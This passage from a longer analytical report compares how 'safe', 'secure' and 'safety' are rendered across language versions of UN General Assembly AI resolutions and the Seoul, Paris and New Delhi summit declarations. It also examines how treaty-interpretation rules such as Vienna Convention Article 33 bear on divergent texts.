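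### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution

The phrase appeared again in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future that world leaders adopted in New York. In English, the Compact applies the three adjectives to "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence", so they cover more than they did in the two resolutions. Governments also committed to an "inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space", where "safe and secure" sounds more like the everyday English pair than two technical requirements.

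In the United Nations' Spanish draft of the Pact, leaders strive for a world that is "seguro" ("safe" in the English) and in which "la seguridad" ("security") of humanity is assured. Using the same Spanish root for both loses no meaning here, because "safe" and "security" appear in different lists. Spanish translators face a difficulty only when "safe" and "secure" appear side by side.

The Spanish draft of the March 2024 resolution used separate words for "safe" and "secure". Its title was *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial*, with *seguros* for "safe" and *protegidos*, "protected", for "secure". The UN General Assembly published the adopted text on 1 April without *protegidos*. An editor may have thought that *seguros* already covered the idea, or that the title read better without a third adjective. A Spanish-speaking delegation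 could also have asked for the change, but there is no evidence of that.

The shorter phrase then became standard. The June 2024 draft of resolution 78/311 uses it throughout, and it appears again in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Spanish preamble of resolution 79/325 recalls resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 by number and date, so the translators did not have to repeat the earlier title. They still translated "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems in paragraph 4(a) as "sistemas de inteligencia artificial seguros y fiables".

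The phrase has a more practical use in paragraph 4(a) than before, because it names the first subject for governments to discuss at the Global Dialogue. A delegation that wanted to discuss the theft of AI models could raise it under "secure" in English and under *seguros* in Spanish. But someone preparing from the Spanish text would see two topics, safety and reliability, and might not think of theft. Like the two earlier resolutions, this one excludes military AI, and the exclusion also covers the work of the panel and the Dialogue.

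The longer Spanish title stayed in use outside the UN. The Argentine scholar Ariel Vercelli, writing about the Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions, cites resolution 78/265 with all three adjectives, as in the draft. AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49*, an entry in an online database of AI laws and policies, similarly gives the date of the English draft as the date of enactment. Relying on the draft makes no difference to the English phrase, which did not change, but a reader who relies on the Spanish draft will believe that the Assembly's text distinguishes "safe" from "secure", when the published version does not.

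## The Seoul and Paris summit texts

The AI summits continued alongside the UN's work, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Governments published their agreements in English, with little translation. The English wording shifted from mostly "safety" in Seoul to only "security" in New Delhi.

| Text | Countries | China | Russia | UK | US | "safe", "safety" | "secure", "security" |
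|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 10 | no | no | yes | yes | 12 | 2 |
| Annex to the Seoul Declaration | 10 | no | no | yes | yes | 15 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | no | no | yes | yes | 26 | 11 |
| Paris statement | 58 | yes | no | no | no | 6 | 2 |
| New Delhi declaration | 90 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 4 |

The counts include section headings and the names of summits and institutions, but not document titles. The European Union (EU) also joined all five texts.

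### Three documents from Seoul

The Seoul summit produced three texts, though people often speak only of "the Seoul Declaration". On 21 May 2024 leaders agreed the declaration and an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed a separate statement the next day. As co-chair with South Korea, the UK government published the leaders' texts in English in *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). All three texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

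The ten countries that signed the declaration and annex were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Others joined them in signing the ministers' statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Spain and the UAE. China signed none of the three, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. A Chinese translation of the Seoul texts could not show that China had read a commitment differently, because China made no commitment in them.

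The leaders described "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity" as "interrelated goals" and repeated the three nouns, or the matching adjectives, throughout the declaration. Ministers used the same three words as the headings of their statement. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley but now shared the agenda with two other aims. The phrase is easy to translate because no language is likely to use one word for both safety and innovation.

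"Safe, secure and trustworthy" occurs eight times in the three documents, one of them in the title of resolution 78/265, which the leaders welcomed. The leaders applied the adjectives to the "design, development, deployment, and use" of AI, much as President Biden had in his 2023 executive order. Ministers applied them variously to AI, AI technologies, the development of AI and the way people use it. They evidently treated the phrase as a formula and gave little thought to what each word described.

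Ministers also paired "safety and security" four times. Their examples of the principles behind "AI safety and security" include transparency, explainability, privacy, accountability, human oversight and data protection. Only privacy and data protection have much to do with keeping attackers out. But under the same heading, "Safety", ministers wanted developers to consider whether a system can withstand "malicious adversarial attacks". They also warned that AI could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or could itself evade human oversight. The heading therefore covers accidents, attacks and misuse, as "safety" did at Bletchley.

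In the annex, the narrowest of the documents, the leaders encouraged their AI safety institutes to share test methods and information about models. The annex uses "safety" fourteen times and "security" once, in the phrase "research security practices", which usually refers to protecting research from theft and foreign interference.

### Translations of the Seoul texts

Official French, Chinese and Arabic versions of the Seoul documents are hard to find, if they exist. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, which is not part of the government, gave the declaration the French title *Déclaration de Séoul pour une IA sûre, novatrice et inclusive*. The English title contains "safe" but not "secure", so the French title does not show how the foundation would have distinguished the two words.

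Korean, the host's language, clearly distinguishes safety from security. It has *anjeon* for safety, *boan* for the security of computers and buildings, and *anbo* for the security of states. *Anjeon* comes from the same characters as the Chinese 安全 (anquan), and *anbo* from the same characters as 安保 (anbao), the word for security in China's nuclear vocabulary.

Japan translated the ministers' statement, and in the version on the website of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is 安全、安心で信頼できるAI. The first word, anzen, has the same characters as the Chinese anquan. The second, anshin, means "peace of mind", so the phrase literally means "safe, reassuring and trustworthy AI". The translators also rendered the principles for "AI safety and security" as principles for safety and peace of mind.

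Anzen and anshin are a stock pair in Japanese, like "safe and secure" in everyday English, and politicians use them about food and earthquakes. The translation sounds natural but loses the technical meaning of "secure". Anshin describes feeling at ease, and a bank's customers may feel at ease with a program that a hacker could take over in minutes. The translators could have used sekyuriti, a common Japanese word for computer security borrowed from English. Japan was one of the countries most committed to the Seoul texts and had led the G7's Hiroshima process, so it seems unlikely that the choice was an attempt to avoid a promise about hackers. It looks more like the UN's use of 可靠 ("reliable") in Chinese, which also completes a familiar pair but loses the meaning of "secure".

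### English came first in Paris

France hosted the Paris summit and co-chaired it with India. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the summit text in English and French on 11 February 2025. The last page of the French version has the note "[Traduit de l'anglais]" ("translated from English").

EU documents confirm this order. The European Commission showed drafts to member states' delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February after they commented, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The text attached to the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is in English, and the cover is marked "OR. en", for an English original.

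Very little changed between that copy and the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In paragraph 4, the participants originally "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the published text they only take note of discussions in other forums. The passages on safety did not change, so governments had settled those words at least four days before the summit ended.

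France's negotiators therefore worked on an English text, like the other negotiators. But the Élysée published the French version in its own name, so it is better evidence than a UN translation of how a government understood the words.

### Safety and security in the Paris versions

The table compares the relevant English phrases with their counterparts in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a Canadian version in French and an unofficial Chinese version. The prime minister's office issued the Canadian text, *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), through the press-release service CNW a day after the summit.

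| English | Élysée | Canada | Chinese (unofficial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, secure and trustworthy (paragraph 2) | sûre, sécurisée, digne de confiance | sûre, digne de confiance | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 |
| safe, secure and trustworthy (paragraph 3) | sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance | sûre, sécuritaire et digne de confiance | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 |
| questions of safety (4) | questions de sécurité | questions de sécurité | 安全 |
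| Trust and Safety (5) | la confiance et la sécurité | la confiance et la sécurité | 信任和安全 |
| AI safety (5) | sécurité de l'IA | sécurité de l'IA | 人工智能安全 |

The adjectives in the Élysée's French text match those in the UN's French version of resolution 78/265, and they keep "safe" distinct from "secure". But the French text translates the noun "safety" as *sécurité*, the ordinary French word for "security", all four times it occurs in the English. The noun "security" does not occur in the English.

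This matters most in paragraph 4, where governments called for worldwide reflection on "questions of safety", sustainable development, innovation and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The English word "safety" suggests faulty or dangerous products. The French *questions de sécurité*, listed with the law of armed conflict, could just as well suggest armies and terrorists. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which makes the military reading less likely, but the phrase could still cover terrorism and spying.

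Many internet companies also use "Trust and Safety", with capital letters, as the name for departments that handle fraud and abusive posts. The drafters may have borrowed it, since they mention "information integrity" two sentences later. Neither the French nor the Chinese phrase has that association, and readers of either would probably think of something broader.

Canadian officials seem to have based their French version on the French government's text or an earlier draft of it. Most sentences are the same in both, including an awkward one about harmonising "la gouvernance actuelle des efforts" ("the current governance of efforts"), where the English text refers to aligning "on-going governance efforts". The Canadian version corrects the spelling of Bletchley and replaces "droits de l'Homme" with "droits de la personne", the usual Canadian term for human rights.

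The Canadian French text also omits "secure" in paragraph 2, where AI is only *sûre* and *digne de confiance*. The English version from the Prime Minister of Canada has all three adjectives there. The omission is almost certainly a slip, since the French text includes "secure" in paragraph 3. It translates the word there as *sécuritaire*, which the federal government had used for "safe" in its Bletchley news release. Canadians who read both would reasonably conclude that the two English words mean the same thing.

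**Chinese.** China signed the statement, but no government seems to have issued an official Chinese text. The version in the table comes from *2025巴黎AI峰会人工智能宣言*, a page on the Chinese automation website ZiDongHua. The page labels it as an AI translation, so it isn't evidence of the Chinese government's views. It uses the same three adjectives as the UN's translators, including 可靠 for "secure", possibly because the program was trained on UN documents or other Chinese texts that use them.

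Chinese state media kept the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in their English reports, as in Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025).

### Other differences between the English and the French

A few differences in the Élysée's version have nothing to do with the vocabulary of safety, but some are at least as large.

In paragraph 3 of the statement, governments wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy "taking into account international frameworks for all". The French has "dans le respect des cadres internationaux" ("in compliance with international frameworks"). One of the listed frameworks, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, opposes using AI to give citizens social scores. A government that wanted such a system could claim to have taken the recommendation into account and rejected it, but could not so easily claim to have complied with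 it. The French version of the sentence is therefore stricter, although neither version is binding.

In the same sentence, the English has "open" AI, which could mean AI whose code or model weights anyone can download. The French has "ouverte à tous" ("open to all"), which is about who may use it. The translator seems to have taken "for all" from the end of the English sentence, where it makes little sense. For "open AI models" in paragraph 1, the Élysée wrote *ouverts* and the Canadians wrote *de source ouverte* ("open-source"), which is more specific.

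Paragraph 5 has two smaller changes. In English, governments "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, while in the Élysée's French they only emphasise it (*soulignons*). The Canadians changed this to *saluons*, which is closer to "commend". *Soulignons* is weak evidence of a French attempt to play down the earlier summits, because the next phrase in the French credits them with a decisive part in strengthening cooperation on AI safety. The second change is that governments promise in English to "continue the work on AI transparency", but in French to strengthen transparency itself.

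### The signatories in Paris

The Élysée's French list has 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The English version lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds international organisations, companies and research institutes, such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. This probably explains why published totals differ slightly.

China was on both lists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris, after sending only a vice minister to Bletchley. In Concordia's English summary, Zhang spoke of safeguarding "AI security". At an event beside the summit, Chinese universities and laboratories launched a China AI "Safety" & Development Association. The two English words very likely translate the same Chinese word, as they did in Xinhua's and the Chinese embassy's accounts of Bletchley.

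Russia was absent from the list. So were the United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed everything at Bletchley and Seoul.

### Why Britain refused

On the day the British government refused to sign the declaration, a spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Vallance (2025), a minister, gave the same two reasons two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question in Parliament. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated them that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

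According to an answer by Clark (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*, the British had worked for wording that would "balance opportunity with security", but the participants could not agree on all parts of the text. The answer does not include the wording Britain wanted, but it shows that the word "security" mattered to the British side, at least as a description of what the text lacked.

The complaint about national security fits the English text of the Paris statement. "Secure" appears only in the three-adjective formula, "security" never appears, and the footnote restricts the statement to civil uses. At Seoul, by contrast, ministers had discussed chemical and biological weapons in some detail. These weapons threaten national security even when the AI that helps to make them is a civilian product. A government concerned about such threats had reason to consider the Paris statement a step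 backwards.

But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the text. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, including one on cybersecurity. Downing Street denied suspicions that Britain was following Washington. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman said "This is about our own national interest" and added that safety had to be "baked into AI from the outset". British officials were therefore still using the word "safety", although the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days. In the July letter, Twycross used "AI security" twice but never "AI safety".

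The British objection that the statement neglected security is harder to explain in French, because the French text uses *sécurité* in four places, including a reference to the *questions de sécurité* on which governments wanted worldwide reflection. The British could clarify that they meant *sécurité nationale*. There is no sign that British and French officials discussed this difference. British negotiators worked from the English text, and none of the ministers' explanations mentions a translation.

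### Why the United States refused

The Law Gazette, a magazine for English lawyers, noted that the American government did not publish its reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns safety or security.

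Vice President JD Vance attacked the word "safety" in a speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, and he warned against "hand-wringing" about it. He also raised a security concern. The German broadcaster DW quoted his warning that cheap technology from authoritarian countries could let them "infiltrate" a nation's information infrastructure. However, Vance was speaking about AI policy in general and did not present either point as the reason the United States refused to sign the summit statement. The statement also says much less about safety than the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States had accepted under President Biden.

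Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. Britain wanted more on security, while the American administration wanted less regulation and, judging by Vance's remarks, less talk of safety. Both governments work in English and were reading the original, so the dispute was about what the text should contain, not how it was translated.

Readers of the English also disagreed about how much safety the statement contained. CSIS wrote that the concept "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents, but this goes too far, because governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Concordia concluded from the same sentence that the signatories treated safety and trust as basic conditions. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, called a leaked version vague and without firm commitments.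 Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the shift away from talk of "AI safety". Since all of them were reading English, their differences came from what each writer had hoped for.

### New Delhi, February 2026

At the next summit, in New Delhi, the governments' declaration no longer used "safe" or "safety" at all. The official English text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants favoured "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognised "the importance of security in AI systems". In the preamble's list of the summit's seven themes, this one appears only as "trustworthiness of AI systems".

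The declaration still alludes to accidents through the word "robust." Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working in conditions its makers did not plan for, so a car tested only in daylight is robust if it also brakes properly at dusk. But "robust" can also mean resistant to attack, and the declaration does not define it.

The section on secure AI was already in its final form in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February. So no delegation removed "safe" in the last hours of the summit, though one may have asked for its removal earlier. The wording would have suited the American government, whose vice president had mocked concern about safety, and the British government, which had renamed its AI Safety Institute. Their preferences are a plausible explanation, but the draft does not record who proposed what.

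Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, and that both the United States and China endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. India's current list has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Britain, and also Russia, which had joined none of the earlier summit declarations.

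Britain's signature on the New Delhi text is a little surprising, given its published reasons for refusing to sign the Paris one. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance, and it does not mention national security. Its phrase "security in AI systems" refers to protecting the systems themselves. Either the British government had become less demanding, or the reasons it published for refusing in Paris were incomplete.

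India published material about the declaration in several of its own languages, but this seems to consist of summaries and press releases. The foreign ministry's Marathi text, *इम्पॅक्ट समिट 2026 चा नवी दिल्ली जाहीरनामा स्वीकाराने समारोप* (2026), is a press release about the adoption. A Hindi page on Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, summarises the declaration and describes frameworks for AI as भरोसेमंद (bharosemand), "trustworthy". Neither is a language version of the declaration. The declaration itself contains one line in Devanagari script, the motto सर्वजन हिताय, सर्वजन सुखाय, explained in the English text as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

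A full Hindi translation would hide the change from "safe" to "secure", because सुरक्षित (surakshit) can mean either. The same could happen in Chinese, because the New Delhi text uses "secure" without "safe", so a translator could choose 安全 for it instead of the UN's 可靠. Chinese readers would then see governments endorse 安全 AI at Bletchley, in Paris and in New Delhi, although the English had changed from "safe" to "secure".

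## Which version counts when language versions differ

The AI summit declarations and the General Assembly's AI resolutions do not bind governments as treaties do, and no rule settles which language version governments should follow. Lawyers sometimes borrow the rules for interpreting treaties written in several languages and apply them to resolutions. Those rules fairly clearly support one reading of the confusing sentence about "the standard of" AI systems in resolution 78/265.

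### Texts that bind and texts that do not

Treaties create legal obligations for the states that join them, but at the AI summits governments made only political commitments and never agreed on an authoritative language. English fills that role in practice, so a French official who doubted a phrase in the Paris statement would probably check the English original.

Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to make recommendations to member states. The Assembly can take binding decisions on some internal matters, such as the UN's budget, but in resolution 78/265 it mostly uses verbs like "encourages" and "calls upon". International courts sometimes use its resolutions as evidence of what states believe the law requires, so their wording can have an indirect legal effect. Little in the AI resolutions would serve as such evidence. Paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, on human rights,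 comes closest, and its Spanish version has "international law" where the English has "international human rights law".

The language rules apply directly to one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its English and French versions have equal authority.

### Article 33 of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules for interpreting treaties. Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language:

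1. Every version that the parties have authenticated, which means formally accepted as definitive, has equal authority, unless they agree that one version prevails.
2. Any other translation counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.
3. Lawyers presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic version.
4. If a comparison reveals a difference, lawyers first try to remove it with the ordinary methods of interpretation. If they fail, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

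Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers start from the usual meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. If the result is still unclear, they may look at drafts and records of the negotiations. These methods come before reconciling the language versions and can make that step unnecessary. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* goes straight from the presumption that the versions mean the same thing to reconciling their differences.

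The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied Article 33 in the LaGrand case of 2001. The United States had executed a German citizen despite the Court's order to wait, and Germany and the United States disagreed about whether such orders were binding. The French version of the Court's Statute referred to measures that "doivent" ("must") be taken, while the English version said "ought to". The Court decided that its orders were binding, reasoning that they would be of little use if governments could ignore them during a case.

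Judges have a good deal of freedom under these rules. *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* describes a "vacuum of practical guidance" on when to compare versions and how to remove differences, and proposes a three-step method. Martino's *Determining Indeterminacy* is more critical, calling the certainty that Article 33 offers a "mere veneer". According to a commentary on *Article 37* of the UN Watercourses Convention, which gives six language versions equal authority, courts often prefer the clearest version or the one in the language they know best.

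Giving a translation as much authority as the negotiated text can also seem odd. An article in the Cambridge International Law Journal gives the example of a 2007 investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia. The delegations negotiated in English, and no member of either spoke the other country's language, yet the treaty has authentic Spanish and Slovak versions. The nuances in those versions came from translators who had not attended the negotiations. The same objection applies to UN resolutions, whose translators usually receive a finished English draft.

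At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the Netherlands suggested that a single language version of the UN Charter should govern, because small differences in translation might cause trouble later. The Soviet Union opposed the idea and prevailed, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's practice. Article 111 makes the Chinese, French, Russian, English and Spanish versions of the Charter equally authentic.

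### How far the treaty rules apply to resolutions

In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ wrote that the treaty rules on interpretation "may provide guidance" for Security Council resolutions. It added that a single body issues these resolutions and that they are drafted differently from treaties, so lawyers should also consider other factors, such as members' statements and later practice. The Court was discussing Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, not Article 33, which covers treaties in more than one language. Applying Article 33 to a General Assembly resolution is therefore an analogy, though a reasonable one.

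In *Voting Procedure on Questions Relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955), the International Court of Justice compared the English and French versions of a UN General Assembly resolution. The Assembly had asked about a voting rule for matters concerning South-West Africa, now Namibia. In English, the question was whether the rule was "a correct interpretation" of an earlier opinion, and in French, whether the rule corresponded to a correct interpretation of it. The Court found that the French expressed the Assembly's intention more precisely, and used the debates to work out which passage of the opinion the Assembly had in mind.

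The UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure* do not rank the language versions or include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The six versions are usually considered equal in status.

The rules also allow translations into other languages if the Assembly so decides. The German translation, the UN General Assembly's *Nutzung der Möglichkeiten sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger Systeme der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), has the same UN document number as the official versions. Its title uses one adjective, *sicher*, for both "safe" and "secure", as the Spanish does with *seguro*. German is not an official UN language, so by analogy with Article 33 this version would have no authority in a dispute.

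The label "Original: English" on a draft does not make the English version more authoritative. A lawyer named Shihata had implied that it did for a Security Council resolution, and *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, answered that the English and French were equally authentic. One version may be closer to what members intended, but the evidence for that reading is the negotiating record, whatever the language. The note also describes a committee report labeled "Original: English–French" because the committee had accepted French amendments to an English draft. The label records how a document was drafted. It can still help a lawyer work out what members intended, because delegations that negotiated in English probably settled their differences in English.

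**Corrections.** When signatories to a treaty agree that it contains an error, the government or organisation that keeps the original normally proposes a correction and gives the parties time to object. The process is less formal for a resolution, where the Secretariat can issue a corrigendum, sometimes for a single language, or replace the document. For example, the cover of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2016) carries the note "Reissued for technical reasons on 21 February 2017", which doesn't explain what changed.

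A delegation that works in the language is the most likely to notice an error. In 1967 the Spanish text of a Security Council resolution changed, probably because remarks by the delegate of Argentina, the Council's only Spanish-speaking member, prompted a second check. A Spanish-speaking sponsor of resolution 78/265, such as Argentina, Chile or Spain, could point out that "human rights" is missing from paragraph 5. Paragraph 2 would be harder to correct because the English is unclear, and an editor would have to decide what the Assembly meant.

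### Applying the method to paragraph 2

In paragraph 2 the Assembly stressed "the need for the standard of" safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to their benefits. Different translators read this as a condition on a standard, a call for new standards, or a need for the systems themselves. Article 33 requires the reader to presume that the Assembly meant the same thing in all six languages, and then to look for that meaning using the ordinary methods of interpretation.

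The English grammar favours the condition, because "the standard" is what should promote and not hinder. The noun is also singular, whereas elsewhere the UN General Assembly used the plural for technical documents, as in "safeguards, practices and standards" in the preamble and "frameworks, practices and standards" in paragraph 6(h). "The standard" in paragraph 2 is therefore more likely to mean a level of quality that AI systems must reach to count as safe, secure and trustworthy. The Arabic version also has the singular, *miʿyār*.

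The rest of the resolution supports this reading. In the preamble, the Assembly stressed the urgency of cooperating to "formulate and use" international standards, so it did not assume that a finished set existed. In paragraph 6, it accepted that governments would have "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which makes a demand for one global standard unlikely. Paragraph 2 ends with the challenges facing developing countries, which would lose the most if the required level were too expensive to reach.

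The draft of 11 March already has the same awkward phrase, so the next place to look would be the records of the negotiations. Earlier drafts might show which delegation asked for "not hinder", and why.

If some doubt remains, the last step is to find the meaning that best reconciles the six versions. The table compares the three candidates.

| Possible meaning | Versions that support it | Difficulty |
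|---|---|---|
| The level required of AI systems should help, not hinder | English, Arabic | Russian and Spanish do not mention a standard |
| Somebody should draw up standards | French draft, Chinese | The other four versions contain no such call |
| The world needs AI systems of this kind | Russian, Spanish | It ignores the standard in the other four |

The condition of promoting rather than hindering digital transformation survives best, because every version contains it in some form. In the UN General Assembly's French draft, the purpose of the standards is to promote, "plutôt que d'entraver" ("rather than hinder"), digital transformation. The Chinese version has 以促进而不是阻碍 ("so as to promote and not hinder"). In the Russian and Spanish versions, the systems must meet the same condition. The versions differ mainly in what must not hinder digital transformation: the level of quality, the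 written standards or the systems.

Reading paragraph 2 as a call for new standards would add a task that four of the six equal versions lack, although it would match the other two and fit well with the preamble. In 1924 the ICJ's predecessor preferred the narrower of two meanings in an English and French text because it was compatible with both. Lawyers do not treat this as a general rule, but it makes sense here. Governments that want new standards can rely on the preamble and paragraph 6(h) in any language.

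This result makes the disagreement over paragraph 2 less serious than a comparison of the words for "standard" alone would suggest. An official who quoted the Chinese version in support of an expensive international certificate would still have to explain how the certificate promoted digital transformation. A developing country could cite any of the six versions to object that the certificate hindered it. The method cannot force either side to accept this, since no court has to rule on the question.

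### "From territories": resolution 242

The best-known dispute over two language versions of a UN text concerns resolution 242, which the Security Council unanimously adopted on 22 November 1967 from a British draft in English. Israel had occupied Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights in the Arab–Israeli war that June, and the resolution called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from the occupied territories".

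The English appears to allow a partial withdrawal, while the French, read literally, requires a complete one. Israel and its supporters relied on the missing "the" and pointed out that the British sponsors had resisted requests to say "all the territories". Arab governments relied on the French and on the preamble, which stresses that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible. Immediately after the vote, the French delegate told the Council that the French text was "equally authentic" with the English.

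Article 33 could be read as favouring the Arab position, because a complete withdrawal would satisfy both versions and a partial one only the English. Supporters of the English reading answer that leaving out "the" was the agreed compromise, and that reading the word back into the text would undo that compromise. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* concludes that the records do not show what the Council intended on this point. Looking for a common intention cannot settle much if members voted for the same words with different intentions.

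The difference between the English and French texts became a political dispute because it concerned identifiable land and the armies on it, and because each side found a version that suited it. Governments already disagreed about the borders, so the British chose loose English wording to win their votes, and the French text then gave one side an extra argument. In resolution 78/265, by contrast, the differences between versions of paragraph 2 do not correspond to any known dispute, and no version requires a government to give anything up.

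Governments can also interpret a resolution as going further than the Security Council agreed, or not as far, without relying on differences between language versions. *Unilateral Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions* (Orakhelashvili, 2010) describes how states do this for political reasons and examines British practice.

### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

The UN dispute over "information security" concerned the word "security", which also causes trouble in the AI texts. Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998 with a draft that became resolution 53/70, whose title refers to "information and telecommunications in the context of international security". The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but governments soon disagreed about what they wanted to secure.

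Western governments preferred the term "cybersecurity", meaning mainly the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia's Information Security Doctrine of 2000 defined information security as the защищённость ("protectedness") of national interests in the information sphere. UN translators later used the adjective from the same root for "secure" in the AI resolutions. But the doctrine is about protecting the state's interests, which a newspaper article or a protest message could threaten without damaging any computer.

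In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct for information security. Governments that accepted it would have cooperated to curb information that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. Western governments saw this as support for censorship. The two sides disagreed about whether what people read could be a threat. Better translation would not have helped, because информационная безопасность does mean "information security", a phrase English-speaking engineers also use for protecting data.

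The dispute also led the Assembly to set up two rival groups to discuss the subject in 2018, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Members voted on both resolutions, and 46 opposed the Russian one. A later working group avoided both sides' preferred terms by discussing "security of and in the use of information and communications technologies", a clumsy phrase that both could accept.

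Governments fought openly over these words because the choice would help decide what a negotiation covered, and because each side had already built policies around its own term. They argued before adoption, when they could still change the text. The differences between the AI translations appeared after delegations had agreed on the English, and the published record contains no objection to them from any delegation. A similar dispute is more likely over paragraph 4(a) of the Assembly's 2025 AI resolution, which makes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems a subject for the Global Dialogue and so affects what governments will discuss.

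### How a mistranslation spreads without legal force

Most people who use a UN resolution do not compare its six language versions. A ministry writing an AI strategy will probably quote the version in its own language. A Chinese official could cite paragraph 2 as a UN call to draw up AI standards, and use it to justify a budget for a standards committee. If somebody then translated the strategy into English, English readers would read that the Assembly had "stressed the need to formulate standards", which is not in the English resolution. They would have to trace the sentence through two translations to find the error.

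Copies also make corrections less effective. A Beijing Normal University website hosts the UN General Assembly's Chinese draft, and the UN cannot update that copy by correcting its own. The AI Standards Hub, an online database for people who work on technical standards, lists the General Assembly's text under the draft's date, 11 March 2024, rather than its adoption date. Engineers drafting a new standard may start from such an entry. If a committee takes its definitions from one language version, the translator's choice of words can end up in a test that companies have to pass.

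When drafting later resolutions, diplomats like to reuse "agreed language", phrases that governments have already accepted, because it saves them from negotiating again. Translators then reuse the matching phrases in their own languages, as they did with the three adjectives in resolution 78/311. An error repeated in a few resolutions becomes the standard translation, and a translator who corrects it may have to explain why the new resolution differs from the old ones.

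Negotiators of any future AI treaty would probably borrow phrases from the Assembly's resolutions, and translators would borrow from the existing language versions. If the parties authenticated the treaty in all six languages, Article 33 would apply in full, and the Chinese word for "reliable", now used where the English has "secure", would have the same legal authority as the English word.

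## Do the translations let governments read different commitments?

No court is likely to decide which language version of an AI resolution is correct, so a government can follow the one in its own language. Evidence that a government has done this would have to come from what its officials said and did, not from comparing the versions.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The language versions of a shared text can differ without any government using the difference to make different commitments. People who worry about words like 安全 (anquan) often fail to distinguish these two claims from each other, or from the claim that one word covers both "safety" and "security".

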